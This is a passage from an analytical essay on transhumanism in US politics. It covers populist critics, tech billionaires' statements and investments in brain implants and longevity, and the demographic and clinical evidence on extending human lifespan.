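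The money is a good reason to suspect influence, but it does not show what Vance believes about human nature. The conclusion follows only because Chronicles counts anyone who wants to speed up AI as a transhumanist. A Catholic with no wish to live past ninety could also want faster AI development. Some transhumanists could want it to slow down, since the Transhumanist Declaration treats reducing existential risks as an urgent priority.

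### Claims about forced implants

Some populists go further and allege secret plans. On 24 February 2021 Bannon promised to show how transhumanism was connected to the creation of the coronavirus in a Wuhan laboratory. A few days earlier his guest Andrew Torba, head of the social network Gab, had said that Silicon Valley elites wanted to "put chips in our brain, put chips in our wrists" and alter human DNA. Torba said that whoever controlled the chips would control the minds of the people carrying them. Media Matters' *Steve Bannon's latest crackpot theory* collects these broadcasts and ridicules the claims without testing them.

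Parts of the story have a basis in fact. Surgeons have given brain implants to volunteers with paralysis, who use them to move a cursor, and to many people with Parkinson's disease, whose symptoms they reduce. Stimulating the brain can sometimes change a patient's mood. But no implant lets an operator dictate what a person thinks, and a mass programme would be very hard to hide because fitting an implant takes a neurosurgeon and an operating theatre. In the passages Media Matters quotes, neither man names a law, contract or document that would compel anybody to have an implant.

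The publisher of *Dark Aeon* includes Covid vaccines in its account of the transhumanist story, and governments did require some workers to take them. The messenger RNA in those vaccines does not enter the cell nucleus, where the DNA is, and the body soon breaks it down. Whether the virus escaped from a laboratory is a separate and serious question, and some American intelligence agencies think it did. But a leak would be evidence of careless virology, not of a plan to replace humanity.

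Several states banned compulsory microchip implants long before these broadcasts, beginning with Wisconsin in 2006. Believers in morphological freedom should support such laws, because they protect the right to refuse that Sandberg thought so important. Dislike of implants does not depend on conspiracy theories. In a November 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 56 per cent of American adults said that widespread use of brain chips to process information far more quickly and accurately would be a bad idea for society, while 13 per cent said it would be a good one. These figures combine adults of all parties, so they cannot show whether Republicans are more hostile than Democrats.

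### Choice and pressure

Transhumanists can reply that the Transhumanist Declaration calls only for voluntary choice, so anyone may stay as God or evolution made them.

In The Harvard Salient's *An Interview with Steve Bannon*, Bannon expects AI, robotics, gene editing and advanced chips to converge until people can become "enhanced" *Homo sapiens*, leaving them with "horrible decisions to make as parents, as individuals". The decision is harder for parents. An adult who refuses an enhancement accepts the disadvantage herself, but a mother who refuses one for her daughter may be sending the girl into a classroom full of enhanced rivals, and her love for her daughter makes it harder to act on her scruples.

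Allen's example of smartphones shows how a free choice can become nearly compulsory. No law makes Americans carry one, but banks, schools and employers increasingly assume that they do. Pressure to accept something does not show that it is bad, however. Parents also feel pressure to teach their children to read, and few people think they should be able to keep a child illiterate without consequences. The populists therefore still need a reason to think enhancement is harmful in itself, and for that they have to return to arguments like those of Kass or Pope Leo.

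Even without such a reason, lawmakers could protect people who refuse enhancements. A law modelled on the bans on compulsory microchips could stop employers and schools from demanding other enhancements. Technoprogressives could support that. Libertarian transhumanists might call it interference with freedom of contract, but that would contradict their own defence that nobody will have to change.

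### The alliance of technology and family

These disputes matter in practice because Trump's second-term coalition includes both sides. An article from John Cabot University (2025), where the transhumanist philosopher Stefan Sorgner teaches, describes the United States as the main political arena for transhumanism, with Musk and Thiel on one side and Bannon on the other.

Katherine Boyle, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, tried to reconcile them in a talk in Washington on 24 February 2025. "All of history is a war between the family and the state", she said, in a passage that The Nerd Reich's *Tech Elites vs. Government* reproduces with hostile comments. She argued that authoritarian regimes attack the family first, and that the state had been winning for decades as industry pulled parents out of the home and wars destroyed families. In her view, technology companies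 could side with the state, as they had during the pandemic, or with the family, the most decentralised authority. They could help families by making it easier to work from home, giving every child a patient AI tutor and making family life more admired.

Ari Schulman, editor of The New Atlantis, asked Boyle whether social conservatives had been wrong to see technology as the villain. According to The New Atlantis' *Look at what technologists do, not what they say*, she said that they should worry much more about biological innovation, which she blamed on the biotech industry and not on Silicon Valley. Her defence is awkward because it concedes that the changes transhumanists want most are the ones conservatives should fear. It also depends on a sharp distinction between two industries that share many investors. The Nerd Reich notes that the main opposition to remote work comes from employers,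 including Musk, which fits badly with the claim that the state is the family's chief enemy.

Others on the right shared Boyle's hope. Michael Toscano and his co-authors wrote in *A Future for the Family*, a statement of principles, that the conflict between family and technology "must be overcome". By the summer of 2026, John Ehrett considered the alliance over. In *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, published in The New Atlantis, he argues that its collapse was inevitable because the two sides had rival ideas of what a person is. Conservatives hold what the economist Thomas Sowell called a "constrained vision". They see a person as having a finite body and a finite life and belonging to a particular family, place and tradition, and they think these limits determine what technology is for. AI enthusiasts, as Ehrett sees them, think people can become whatever they want.

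Ehrett says the alliance broke over the practical question of what people who lose their jobs to AI should do instead. An investor once told him that AI would produce a flood of small businesses. When Ehrett asked what kind, the man paused, then described AI replacements for call centres. Ehrett writes that a single mother who loses a call-centre job cannot wait for a basic income that might arrive around 2040. He also distrusts appeals to the national interest by Palantir's leaders, which he says have in practice meant "a blank check" for the industry and an endless race with China.

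Ehrett shows that the technologists got their way, but his evidence that rival philosophies made this inevitable is weaker. He counts wider access to abortion pills and the spread of online gambling among the social conservatives' defeats, but libertarians with no interest in becoming posthuman could have brought about both. Money and access to the president could explain much of the rest. Coalitions have also sometimes survived philosophical disagreement. An essay in City Journal recalls that libertarians and traditionalists worked together during the Cold War because they had a common enemy in communism, and suggests that "woke progressivism" could now play that part. *Machine Learning MAGA*, in the left-wing Truthdig, reports that some of Trump's traditionalist supporters are adopting transhumanist ideas. Ehrett's point about jobs still holds, because voters are likely to notice if they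 lose their work to their own party's allies.

### Bills and coalitions

Hawley ended his 2025 speech by proposing to reserve most jobs for humans, including driving and giving critical medical advice. He also proposed letting people sue companies that train AI on their data, having the government inspect the most advanced systems, and considering age checks for chatbots. None of these proposals would restrict gene editing, life extension or brain implants. James Pethokoukis, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, called the speech "thoroughly Down Wing".

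The American Conservative's *The Severe Downsides of 'Transhumanism' Paranoia* offers an explanation for the gap. It describes transhumanism as a fringe notion that serves Hawley as "a useful foil" for selling policies that favour unions. It also notes that Rachel Bovard, who spoke at the same conference, called transhumanism boring while describing it as an existential threat. The magazine would prefer more automation, partly because robots could replace migrant workers. The charge of using transhumanism as a foil fits Hawley's record better than that of Bannon or Allen, who attacked it years before the subject became a theme at conservative conferences.

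That record is mostly about labour, children and AI. Hawley claimed some of the credit for killing a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, so the vote is a poor measure of the populists' strength. He introduced a bipartisan bill on children and chatbots in 2025. In June 2026, a week after the House passed his bill to stop employers from dragging out contract talks, he told the Teamsters union that large corporations had "lost their moral compass", according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026). He disagrees with many left-wing transhumanists about basic income. In *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, he argues that paying people to do nothing would deepen their problem, because work gives them dignity as well as wages.

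Bannon has gone further in working with the left, backing a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to ban new data centres. He says that if the country gets AI wrong, "none of that other stuff is going to matter". The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers* reports that the two camps share worries about power and water use, lost jobs, surveillance and the size of the technology companies. Campaign advertisements criticising data centres had appeared in more than 70 congressional races since 2025. But in early September 2026 Sanders's bill had no co-sponsors in the Senate, and the House version had 14 supporters, all Democrats.

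On 15 September 2026 Bannon and Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, organised the event, and its 33 principles include keeping humans in charge of AI, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026). A transhumanist worried about existential risk could agree with that principle. The two men agreed that AI companies had too much power but disagreed about China, as Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology altogether.

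*AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Sanders and Bannon also disagreed about who should act. Sanders favoured legislation, while Bannon preferred executive action by the president because he thought a law would take too long. Bannon's approach depends on Trump, who had told reporters two days earlier that "whoever wins AI, wins".

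## What technology entrepreneurs have said and funded

Bannon and Hawley, like Boucher and McAvan on the left, make large claims about a small number of very rich men. Much of what those men have said and paid for is public, but some have said far more than others. Larry Page and Jeff Bezos have money linked to efforts to extend life but have said little about it. Ray Kurzweil has written books about immortality but invested much less. Most of the money has gone into private companies, which don't have to publish accounts, so many of the reported figures come from press releases or journalists' unnamed sources.

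### Peter Thiel

Thiel co-founded PayPal and made the first outside investment in Facebook. His essay *The Education of a Libertarian* appeared in 2009 in Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute. In its opening lines he rejects high taxes, totalitarianism and "the ideology of the inevitability of the death of every individual", and says he still calls himself a libertarian for these reasons.

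The rest of the essay is about politics, and he does not mention death again. The essay's most quoted line is that he no longer believes "freedom and democracy are compatible". He looks for an escape from politics in the internet, space travel and "seasteading" (settling the oceans), but not in medicine. He also warns against the utopian belief that technology will guarantee a freer future.

Thiel had by then given money to anti-ageing research. In 2006 he pledged $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation, a charity co-founded by the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, mostly to match other people's gifts. He later supported de Grey's next charity, the SENS Research Foundation, which merged with another longevity group in 2024. He gave $500,000 to the Seasteading Institute in 2008, and more than $1 million over several years to the Singularity Institute, a research group on advanced AI now called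 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His venture firm, Founders Fund, has invested in the anti-ageing company NewLimit and in Neuralink. He has also signed up for cryonics, though he said in 2023 that he did so partly as an ideological statement and did not necessarily expect it to work.

In June 2025 the New York Times published an interview with Thiel by its columnist Ross Douthat. Douthat said that some people in AI hope for transhumanism, through either a successor species or a merger of mind and machine, and that he thought Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity* (Heer, 2025) reprints Thiel's reply. He hesitated, said he didn't know, and said that many other questions were implicit in this one. When Douthat asked directly whether the human race should survive, Thiel answered "Yes" and added that he would also like "us to radically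 solve these problems".

Thiel then described the transhumanist ideal as transforming the natural body into an immortal one. Cross-dressing and sex changes did not go far enough for him, and Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, quotes him as saying "we want more transformation than that", including the ability to change one's heart, mind and whole body. He attributed a similar complaint to orthodox Christianity, which holds that changing the body is not enough because the soul must change too. Asked about uploading, he said he would rather have his body than a computer program simulating him.

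Heer infers from the interview that Thiel and his fellow billionaires are sick of the human species. Thiel's hesitation is weak evidence for that, because he did answer yes. The question followed one about successor species, so he may have been unsure whether a radically changed humanity would count as the human race enduring. Torres, a philosopher and prominent critic of transhumanism, goes further, saying that Thiel apparently wants a new species to "rule the world", which nothing in the quoted remarks supports. Thiel's wish for a radical change in the human body is much clearer, because he stated it himself.

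In the interview, Thiel described transhumanism as an ideal that falls short and did not call himself a transhumanist. He calls himself a libertarian and a Christian.

### Elon Musk

Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, founded Neuralink in 2016 to develop implants that connect the brain to a computer. His stated reason has changed little. In a 2018 interview, quoted in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he compared humans living alongside smarter machines to gorillas and chimpanzees, which survive in small parts of a world run by humans. He said Neuralink's long-term aspiration was "to achieve a symbiosis with artificial intelligence", and so a "democratization of intelligence" that would prevent a monopoly. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) describes medical uses as a step towards that goal. Ma (2024), in *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a professional gamer*, reports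 that he repeated the goal that year. AIChief's *Neuralink's Long-Term Goal* summarises testimony in which he said the company's main objective was AI safety.

Neuralink's implant is a medical device. On 28 January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive one. Vance, in *The Merge*, describes him as having AI "fused right into his brain", but the account of the operation is more modest. A robot sewed fine electrode threads into the part of his brain that controls movement, and the implant reads signals there so that he can move a cursor by thinking about it. This is therapy, because it restores an ability he had lost. Nobody has yet received a Neuralink implant to exceed normal human abilities.

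Neuralink has progressed more slowly than Musk forecast. At the end of 2025, when 12 paralysed patients had implants, he promised "high-volume production" and fully automated surgery in 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Neuralink plans 'high-volume' brain implant production by 2026, Musk says*. In November 2026 the company reported more than 30 participants. It had just received permission from the FDA, the American drug and device regulator, for its first pivotal trial, a study meant to support an application for approval. Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* notes that the implant is still investigational and that Neuralink did not disclose the trial's size or length.

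PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026), a partial list of investments in brain-computer interfaces, records five Neuralink financings worth $1.24 billion, the latest for $650 million in June 2025. The true total is probably higher, because the index lists only about $66 million up to 2019, while the company said by July 2019 that it had received $158 million, including $100 million from Musk.

Musk said in a 2022 interview that people should not try to live for a really long time, because most never change their minds and society would suffocate, although *Eternal youth and billionaire biohacking* (Stewart, Halliday and Ferber), a podcast from the British magazine Prospect, includes him among the super-rich who have been preoccupied with extending life. His stated concern is the survival of the species. At Davos in January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, he said that conscious life might exist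 only on Earth and that people must do everything possible to ensure "the light of consciousness is not extinguished".

Musk has not adopted the word "transhumanist". He has called himself pro-human and, as Boucher and McAvan found, a utopian anarchist.

### Sam Altman

Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, set out the idea behind brain-computer interfaces in a 2017 blog post called "The Merge". He argued that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces would all arrive unless people destroyed themselves first. Humans could then either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence", meaning the small program that starts a larger one and then drops out of use, or find a good way to merge with machines. He thought a merger was probably the best outcome, and that it had already begun because phones and social media directed much of what people did. The forms of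 merger he described ranged from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot.

Altman now has a company with the same name, Merge Labs, which aims to connect brains to AI without invasive surgery, partly by using ultrasound. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it was joining the company's first large funding round. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) names Altman as a co-founder "in a personal capacity" and gives the company's mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026), citing Bloomberg, puts the round at $252 million and lists Bain Capital and the video-game entrepreneur Gabe Newell among the other investors. According to Gülen (2026), in *OpenAI secures largest stake in $250 million Merge Labs seed round*, the deal valued the company at $850 million and OpenAI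 put in the most, which means Altman runs the largest investor in a company he helped to found. Merge Labs is still a research laboratory and has no product on sale.

Sam Altman's largest known investment in extending life is the $180 million he put into Retro Biosciences, which aims to add ten years to healthy human life. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) dates the investment to 2022, though it became public in March 2023. Retro said in 2025 that it would test its first drug, for Alzheimer's disease, in Australia. Altman invested about twice as much, $375 million, in Helion, a nuclear fusion company.

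In 2018 Altman also joined the waiting list of Nectome, a start-up that proposed to preserve customers' brains well enough that future technology might read their memories. Joining required a refundable $10,000 deposit, and the procedure would have killed the customer. Altman told MIT Technology Review that he assumed his brain would one day be uploaded. Torres treats this as a commitment to "digital eugenics", the replacement of biological people by digital ones. The deposit shows Altman's interest, but it is weak evidence that he wants everyone else to be uploaded too.

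Altman does not call himself a transhumanist. He presented "The Merge" as a prediction and as advice on how to survive what he predicted, not as a statement of a movement's beliefs.

### Ray Kurzweil

Kurzweil, who invented a reading machine for the blind and joined Google in 2012, has said more than anyone else in this section and funded less. He predicts that the Singularity will come by 2045 and that humans will merge with machines, and he expects medicine to defeat ageing along the way. He has kept his late father's papers, hoping to create an artificial version of him. The Nation's *Silicon Valley's Quest to Build God and Control Humanity* describes him as the chief representative of transhumanists "waiting for the coming technological Rapture". When the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn pointed out that his ideas closely resembled Christian ones, he replied by email that the metaphors were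 essentially equivalent and that answers to existential questions are always metaphorical.

His ventures are small compared with the other men's. He co-founded a business that sells longevity supplements, and in 2008 he co-founded Singularity University, which, despite its name, is a training company for executives and entrepreneurs. He has also arranged for Alcor, the cryonics company that More once ran, to preserve his body after he dies.

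In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil calls himself a "Singularitarian", meaning someone who expects the Singularity and shapes their life around it. He argues that people who merge with machines will still be human, because reaching beyond limits is the essence of being human. He is therefore uneasy with words that suggest leaving humanity behind, although his hopes for the body and mind are closer to those in the Transhumanist FAQ than those of anyone else discussed here.

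### Jeff Bezos, Larry Page and Brian Armstrong

Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has reportedly invested in Altos Labs, the largest anti-ageing company, which studies ways to rejuvenate cells. Altos started in 2022 with $3 billion from investors and is probably the largest bioscience start-up ever, according to National Geographic. Press reports have named Bezos as an investor since 2021, but both National Geographic and Gioino (2026), in *'Some of today's billionaires seemingly want to live forever'*, still use the word "reportedly". The size of his stake is unknown. He certainly invested in Unity Biotechnology, which tried to treat diseases of ageing by clearing worn-out cells from the body and decided to wind itself up in 2025 after disappointing trials.

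Bezos has said almost nothing about extending life. In his last letter to shareholders as Amazon's chief executive, in 2021, he quoted the biologist Richard Dawkins on the constant work living things must do to stave off death, but he meant it as a lesson for companies that want to remain distinctive. He has not described himself as a transhumanist.

In 2013 Page, who co-founded Google, backed Calico, the first of the big anti-ageing companies, with Google's money rather than his own. In 2014 Google and the drug company AbbVie agreed to invest up to $1.5 billion between them in joint research. After more than a decade, Calico still has no drug on the market. One of its main candidates failed in a trial of patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease, in early 2025.

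The public knows Page's opinions mostly from other people's accounts. Musk has often described an argument in which Page called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans over future digital minds. The physicist Max Tegmark, who witnessed a similar argument, wrote that Page saw digital life as a desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Page has not published his own version or called himself a "transhumanist".

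Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, is more open. He co-founded NewLimit, whose website reads "Diseases, then longevity". He and his co-founder first committed $110 million, and outside investors added $130 million in May 2025. NewLimit is searching for combinations of proteins that make old cells behave like young ones, which is called reprogramming. A rival company, Life Biosciences, is moving faster. The first human trial of reprogramming began in April 2026, when doctors working with Life Biosciences injected a treatment into the eye of a man with glaucoma. Like Page and Bezos, Armstrong has not called himself a transhumanist, and he prefers to talk about health and the freedom of parents and patients.

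### Bryan Johnson

Johnson sold his payments company, Braintree, to PayPal for $800 million in 2013. He founded Kernel in 2016 to build brain implants and put $100 million into it. The company later switched to a helmet that measures brain activity from outside the skull. In a 2017 Verge article, he said the most important thing humanity could work on was human intelligence, specifically "the ability to co-evolve with artificial intelligence". That is close to Musk's reason for Neuralink, but Johnson saw AI more as an opportunity than a threat.

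Bryan Johnson, the founder of Braintree, is now better known for experiments on himself. *I hope the "Don't Die" guys die* (Rajan, 2025) quotes a New Yorker profile saying that he spends a quarter of a million dollars a year trying to live forever. He limits himself to 1,977 calories a day, has his abdominal muscles stimulated, and publishes the resulting measurements online. Earlier reports put the cost at $2 million a year, so the figure depends on the year and on what the reporter counts. Rajan calls him a billionaire, but the price Braintree sold for makes that doubtful.

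Johnson leads a movement called Don't Die, sells supplements and food under the name Blueprint, and said in 2025 that he was starting a religion. He has his own name for his beliefs and does not campaign under the transhumanist label. Of these men, he comes closest to living as FM-2030 recommended.

### Embryo screening and editing

Several of the same investors have backed companies that work on embryos. Altman invested in Genomic Prediction, one of the first firms to screen embryos for the risk of common diseases. Armstrong invested in Orchid, and Founders Fund invested in Nucleus Genomics, which raised $14 million in January 2025. The sums are small compared with those for anti-ageing research, and the investors have not disclosed their individual shares.

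Editing embryos would go further than choosing among them. In autumn 2025 the company Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million to find out whether anyone could safely correct disease-causing genes in an embryo, a change that later generations would inherit. The Wall Street Journal reported that its backers included Armstrong and Altman. Altman's husband, Oliver Mulherin, said he had led the couple's investment. Preventive says it will not attempt a pregnancy unless research shows the technique to be safe. It cannot currently run a legal trial in the United States because Congress forbids the FDA to consider applications involving edited embryos.

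Armstrong has been the most candid about wanting more than disease prevention. In 2025 he called a set of future reproductive technologies, including embryo editing, the "Gattaca stack". The name is a surprising way to promote them, because the 1997 film *Gattaca* is about a society that discriminates against people whose parents did not select their genes.

### Gifts to transhumanist organisations

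None of these men is known to have made a large gift to Humanity+. One documented donor was Jeffrey Epstein, a financier rather than a technology entrepreneur. In July 2019 the New York Times reported that a charity he had established gave $20,000 in 2011 to the World Transhumanist Association, as Humanity+ was still legally called, three years after he pleaded guilty in Florida to soliciting a minor for prostitution. The newspaper also cited the résumé of Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was then vice chairman of Humanity+, as showing that Epstein's foundation had helped pay his salary. People who had talked with Epstein told the newspaper that he wanted to spread his genes by fathering many children at his ranch in New Mexico, and that he was interested in cryonics.

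The documents show that Epstein gave money and that at least one officer of the organisation benefited from his support. They do not show that the other members knew about his plans, and $20,000 would not have bought much influence over them. But his plan to spread his genes is the kind of scheme the movement's opponents expect from it, and an association that had barred racists as affiliates might have asked harder questions about a convicted donor.

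Larger gifts went to research charities founded by people from the movement or close to it. Thiel, for example, gave to the Methuselah Foundation and the Singularity Institute. In 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on AI safety. The institute does not promote transhumanism. It later organised the assembly where Bannon and Sanders spoke.

| Recipient | Source of the money | Amount | Date |
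|---|---|---|---|
| Altos Labs | investors, reportedly including Bezos | $3 billion | 2022 |
| Neuralink | five financings in PL Neuro's index | $1.24 billion | 2017–2025 |
| Merge Labs | OpenAI and other investors | about $250 million | 2026 |
| Retro Biosciences | Altman | $180 million | 2022 |
| Preventive | investors including Altman and Armstrong | about $30 million | 2025 |
| Methuselah Foundation | Thiel (pledge) | $3.5 million | 2006 |
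| Humanity+ | all sources | $263,171 | year to June 2025 |
| World Transhumanist Association | Epstein's charity | $20,000 | 2011 |

At its latest rate of income, Humanity+ would need more than 11,000 years to receive what Altos raised at its launch. Thiel's pledge is large by the charities' standards but less than one-fiftieth of Altman's investment in Retro. The comparison is imperfect because investors, unlike donors, hope to get their money back with a profit.

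Gioino reports that the Swiss bank UBS counted 440 "moonshot billionaires", who back risky and radical technologies and are worth a combined $5.6 trillion. That figure is their entire wealth, not the amount they have invested in longevity, and the group also includes people who invest in AI, clean energy or robots. AI alone accounts for nearly 40 per cent of the group's wealth. The economist Joel Mokyr, who shared the Nobel Prize in 2025, told the bank that longevity research is easy to fund because some billionaires "seemingly want to live forever" and can afford to lose the money. Nobody has published a total for what they have spent on it.

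### Life-extension advocates in government

Jim O'Neill is the clearest case of a life-extension advocate in high office. He helped run Thiel's foundation, sat on the board of the Seasteading Institute and was chief executive of the SENS Research Foundation from 2019 to 2021. In June 2025 the Senate confirmed him as deputy secretary of health and human services, the second-ranking post in the department that contains the FDA and the National Institutes of Health. In August he also became acting director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He left both posts in February 2026, when the White House planned to nominate him to lead the National Science Foundation.

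In a 2014 speech at a SENS conference, O'Neill addressed the question that divides libertarian and left-wing transhumanists over an anti-ageing pill. He proposed that the FDA approve drugs once their makers had shown them to be safe, and let patients use them at their own risk while companies gathered evidence that they worked. The FDA did not adopt that rule while he was in office, and doing so would have required Congress to change the law.

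Other officials came from Thiel's businesses. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, was once Thiel's chief of staff, and Vice President Vance worked at one of Thiel's investment firms. Neither came from longevity circles or has campaigned for longer lives. Musk advised the White House on cutting the federal workforce from January to May 2025. That February, Reuters reported that the cuts had removed FDA employees who reviewed Neuralink's applications, though the agency soon asked some of its dismissed staff to come back.

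## Would much longer lives be possible and good?

O'Neill wanted patients to have early access to drugs that slow ageing, and investors have put billions of dollars into looking for them. Nobody has yet shown that any drug makes healthy people live longer. Life expectancy in rich countries has kept rising for other reasons, but more slowly than it used to, and demographers disagree about how much further it can go.

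### Limits to life expectancy

In a paper published in *Nature Aging* in October 2024, the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues analysed deaths between 1990 and 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries whose people live longest. Life expectancy rose over the period, but at a slowing pace. They estimated that no more than about 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men are likely to reach 100, and concluded that "radical life extension" is implausible in this century without a way to slow ageing itself.

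They used that phrase to mean a rise in life expectancy at birth of three years per decade, which is much less than transhumanists have in mind. It is only a little faster than the old trend. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) recall in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* that two other demographers reported two decades ago that women's life expectancy in the record-holding country had risen by three months a year for 160 years. Olshansky's conclusion is therefore that even the old trend is coming to an end.

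Large gains in life expectancy are now harder to achieve, partly because an adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years of age. If medicine halved the risk at every age, a person of 68 would face the risk that a person of 60 faces now, and life expectancy would rise by somewhat less than eight years. A second halving would add about the same again. Gains came faster in the early twentieth century because many of the lives saved were children's, and a child who survives gains most of a lifetime. Few children in rich countries now die.

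Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, measured this effect in 23 rich countries. They used cohort life expectancy, the average lifespan of people born in a given year, which has to be forecast if some of them are still alive. Among people born between 1900 and 1938, the figure for the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each year of birth. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. For people born between 1939 and 2000, six forecasting methods gave gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per year of birth, a drop of 37 to 52 per cent, and no group was forecast to reach an average of 100. In Switzerland, deaths before age five accounted for more than half the slowdown.

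Forecasts of this kind have underestimated lifespans before. When Andrade and colleagues applied five of the methods to people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans they already knew, one method's estimates were 2.4 years too low on average. That error is 79 per cent of the gap the method now predicts between the old trend and future lifespans. Another method was off by only 0.4 years on average, with errors in both directions. Even if death rates fall twice as fast as forecast, Swiss life expectancy would rise by 0.32 years per birth year, compared with 0.52 earlier. The slowdown is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

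Bonnet and colleagues found a more hopeful pattern in 450 regions of Western Europe, home to about 400 million people. Average gains in life expectancy fell from about 100 days a year before 2005 to 55 in 2018–19 for men, and from 72 days to 35 for women. But gains held up better in the tenth of regions where people live longest, and Bonnet and colleagues take this as a sign that longevity can still increase. Men's gains in those regions fell less than women's, from 90 days a year in the 1990s to 77 in the 2010s, compared with a fall from 60 to 44 for women. Much of the general slowdown came from deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, which rose in large parts of Germany and France. People of that age are far from any biological limit, so better public health could restore some of the lost gains.

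Life expectancy gains of 77 days a year could not bring radical life extension, because adding twenty years would take about 95 years. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey hopes treatments will one day improve so fast that people's remaining life expectancy grows as they get older. He calls this "escape velocity" (de Grey 2004, *Escape Velocity*), and it would take gains of more than 365 days a year.

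Ordinary medicine has also not changed one pattern at the oldest ages. Death rates in different populations converge with age, because rates that are lower in youth rise more steeply later. *The Compensation Effect of Mortality* (Gavrilova and Gavrilov, 2025) used United Nations figures for 1980 to 2020 to estimate the age at which the rates meet. For industrialised countries with good records, that age was between 95 and 100, about the same as in estimates made more than thirty years earlier.

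Ageing might still be slowed. William Mair, a biologist interviewed in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024), agrees with Olshansky that medicine did not slow ageing between 1990 and 2019, but points out that no treatment meant to do so was in use. Past data therefore cannot predict the effect of such a treatment. Mair also notes that worms, flies and mice live longer and develop diseases of old age later when they eat 20 to 30 per cent fewer calories. That makes slower ageing in humans conceivable, but a treatment that adds months to a mouse's life of two or three years may add little to a human life of eighty.

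### A life without ageing

Suppose medicine abolished ageing and left everyone with a constant 0.1 per cent chance of dying each year from accidents, violence and infections. That is roughly the risk for a forty-year-old in a rich country today. People would then live another 1 ÷ 0.001 = 1,000 years on average, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six.

Ending ageing would not make anybody immortal. If everyone had a constant 0.1 per cent chance of dying each year, the chance of surviving *n* years would be 0.999ⁿ. Half of all people would die within about 693 years (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.999). The mean survival time would be higher than the median because a minority would live for several thousand years. About one person in ten would die within the first century, 37 per cent would live another thousand years, and fewer than one in 20,000 would live another ten thousand.

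How long people would live without ageing depends heavily on the risk of death assumed. According to *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*, if Swiss people kept the death rate of a 20-year-old for ever, about 0.035 per cent a year, their median lifespan would be 1,992 years. With the death rate of an eight-year-old, it would be 10,395 years. With that of a 110-year-old, the median person would have one year left. A treatment that only stopped ageing would therefore do little for people who were already very old. They would need rejuvenation to live much longer.

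These figures come from thought experiments. The same paper argues that mutations building up in the body's cells would still limit how long people live.

### Trials in people

Pinnelli, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Geroscience Into Clinical Practice*, reviewed research published up to August 2026 and concluded that no drug has been definitively shown to lengthen life in healthy people. Because a trial that measured length of life directly could take decades, researchers use substitutes, such as blood tests, physical strength or the time until people develop a disease of old age. An improvement in these measures may not mean a longer life.

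The best-known plan for a better test is TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin). Metformin is a cheap diabetes drug that has lengthened the lives of mice and worms. The trial would measure whether it delays heart disease, cancer, cognitive decline and death as a group. If it delayed them all, that would be good evidence that it acted on ageing as well as on a single disease. Scientists have been planning TAME for about a decade, but according to *Silencing without clearing*, a review from October 2026, it has no funding and has not enrolled anybody. Part of the difficulty is presumably that a company gains little from a new use for a drug that anyone can manufacture.

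The case for metformin has also become weaker. A British study of medical records found that diabetics taking it had lower death rates than people without diabetes, but a later Danish study did not confirm this. In the lifespan.io interview *Nir Barzilai*, the scientist who leads TAME calls both studies flawed and argues that other evidence favours the drug, at least after fifty. But *Inflammaging* reports that metformin did not improve physical performance, daily activities or quality of life in the MET-PREVENT trial of frail older people with weak muscles. Barzilai expects the drug company Eli Lilly to run a trial like TAME with one of its newer drugs for diabetes and obesity, and thinks that about 2,000 participants would be enough.

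Rapamycin, a drug that suppresses the immune system in transplant patients, has the best record in mice, but the results in people are mixed. The PEARL trial gave 114 healthy volunteers aged 50 to 85 a placebo or one of two low weekly doses for 48 weeks. According to *Which Approach to Choose to Counteract Musculoskeletal Aging?*, people on the higher dose gained lean tissue and reported less pain, but neither dose changed abdominal fat or bone density. The trial mainly tested safety, and it found no worrying pattern of side effects apart from more stomach complaints.

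Earlier trials tested a related drug, everolimus, in people over 65. *Bench to bedside* recounts that people who had finished a six-week course responded better to a flu vaccine. A second trial, which included another drug of the same type, found fewer infections. These results were among the most promising in the field, but in 2019 the second drug failed to reduce respiratory illness in a larger trial.

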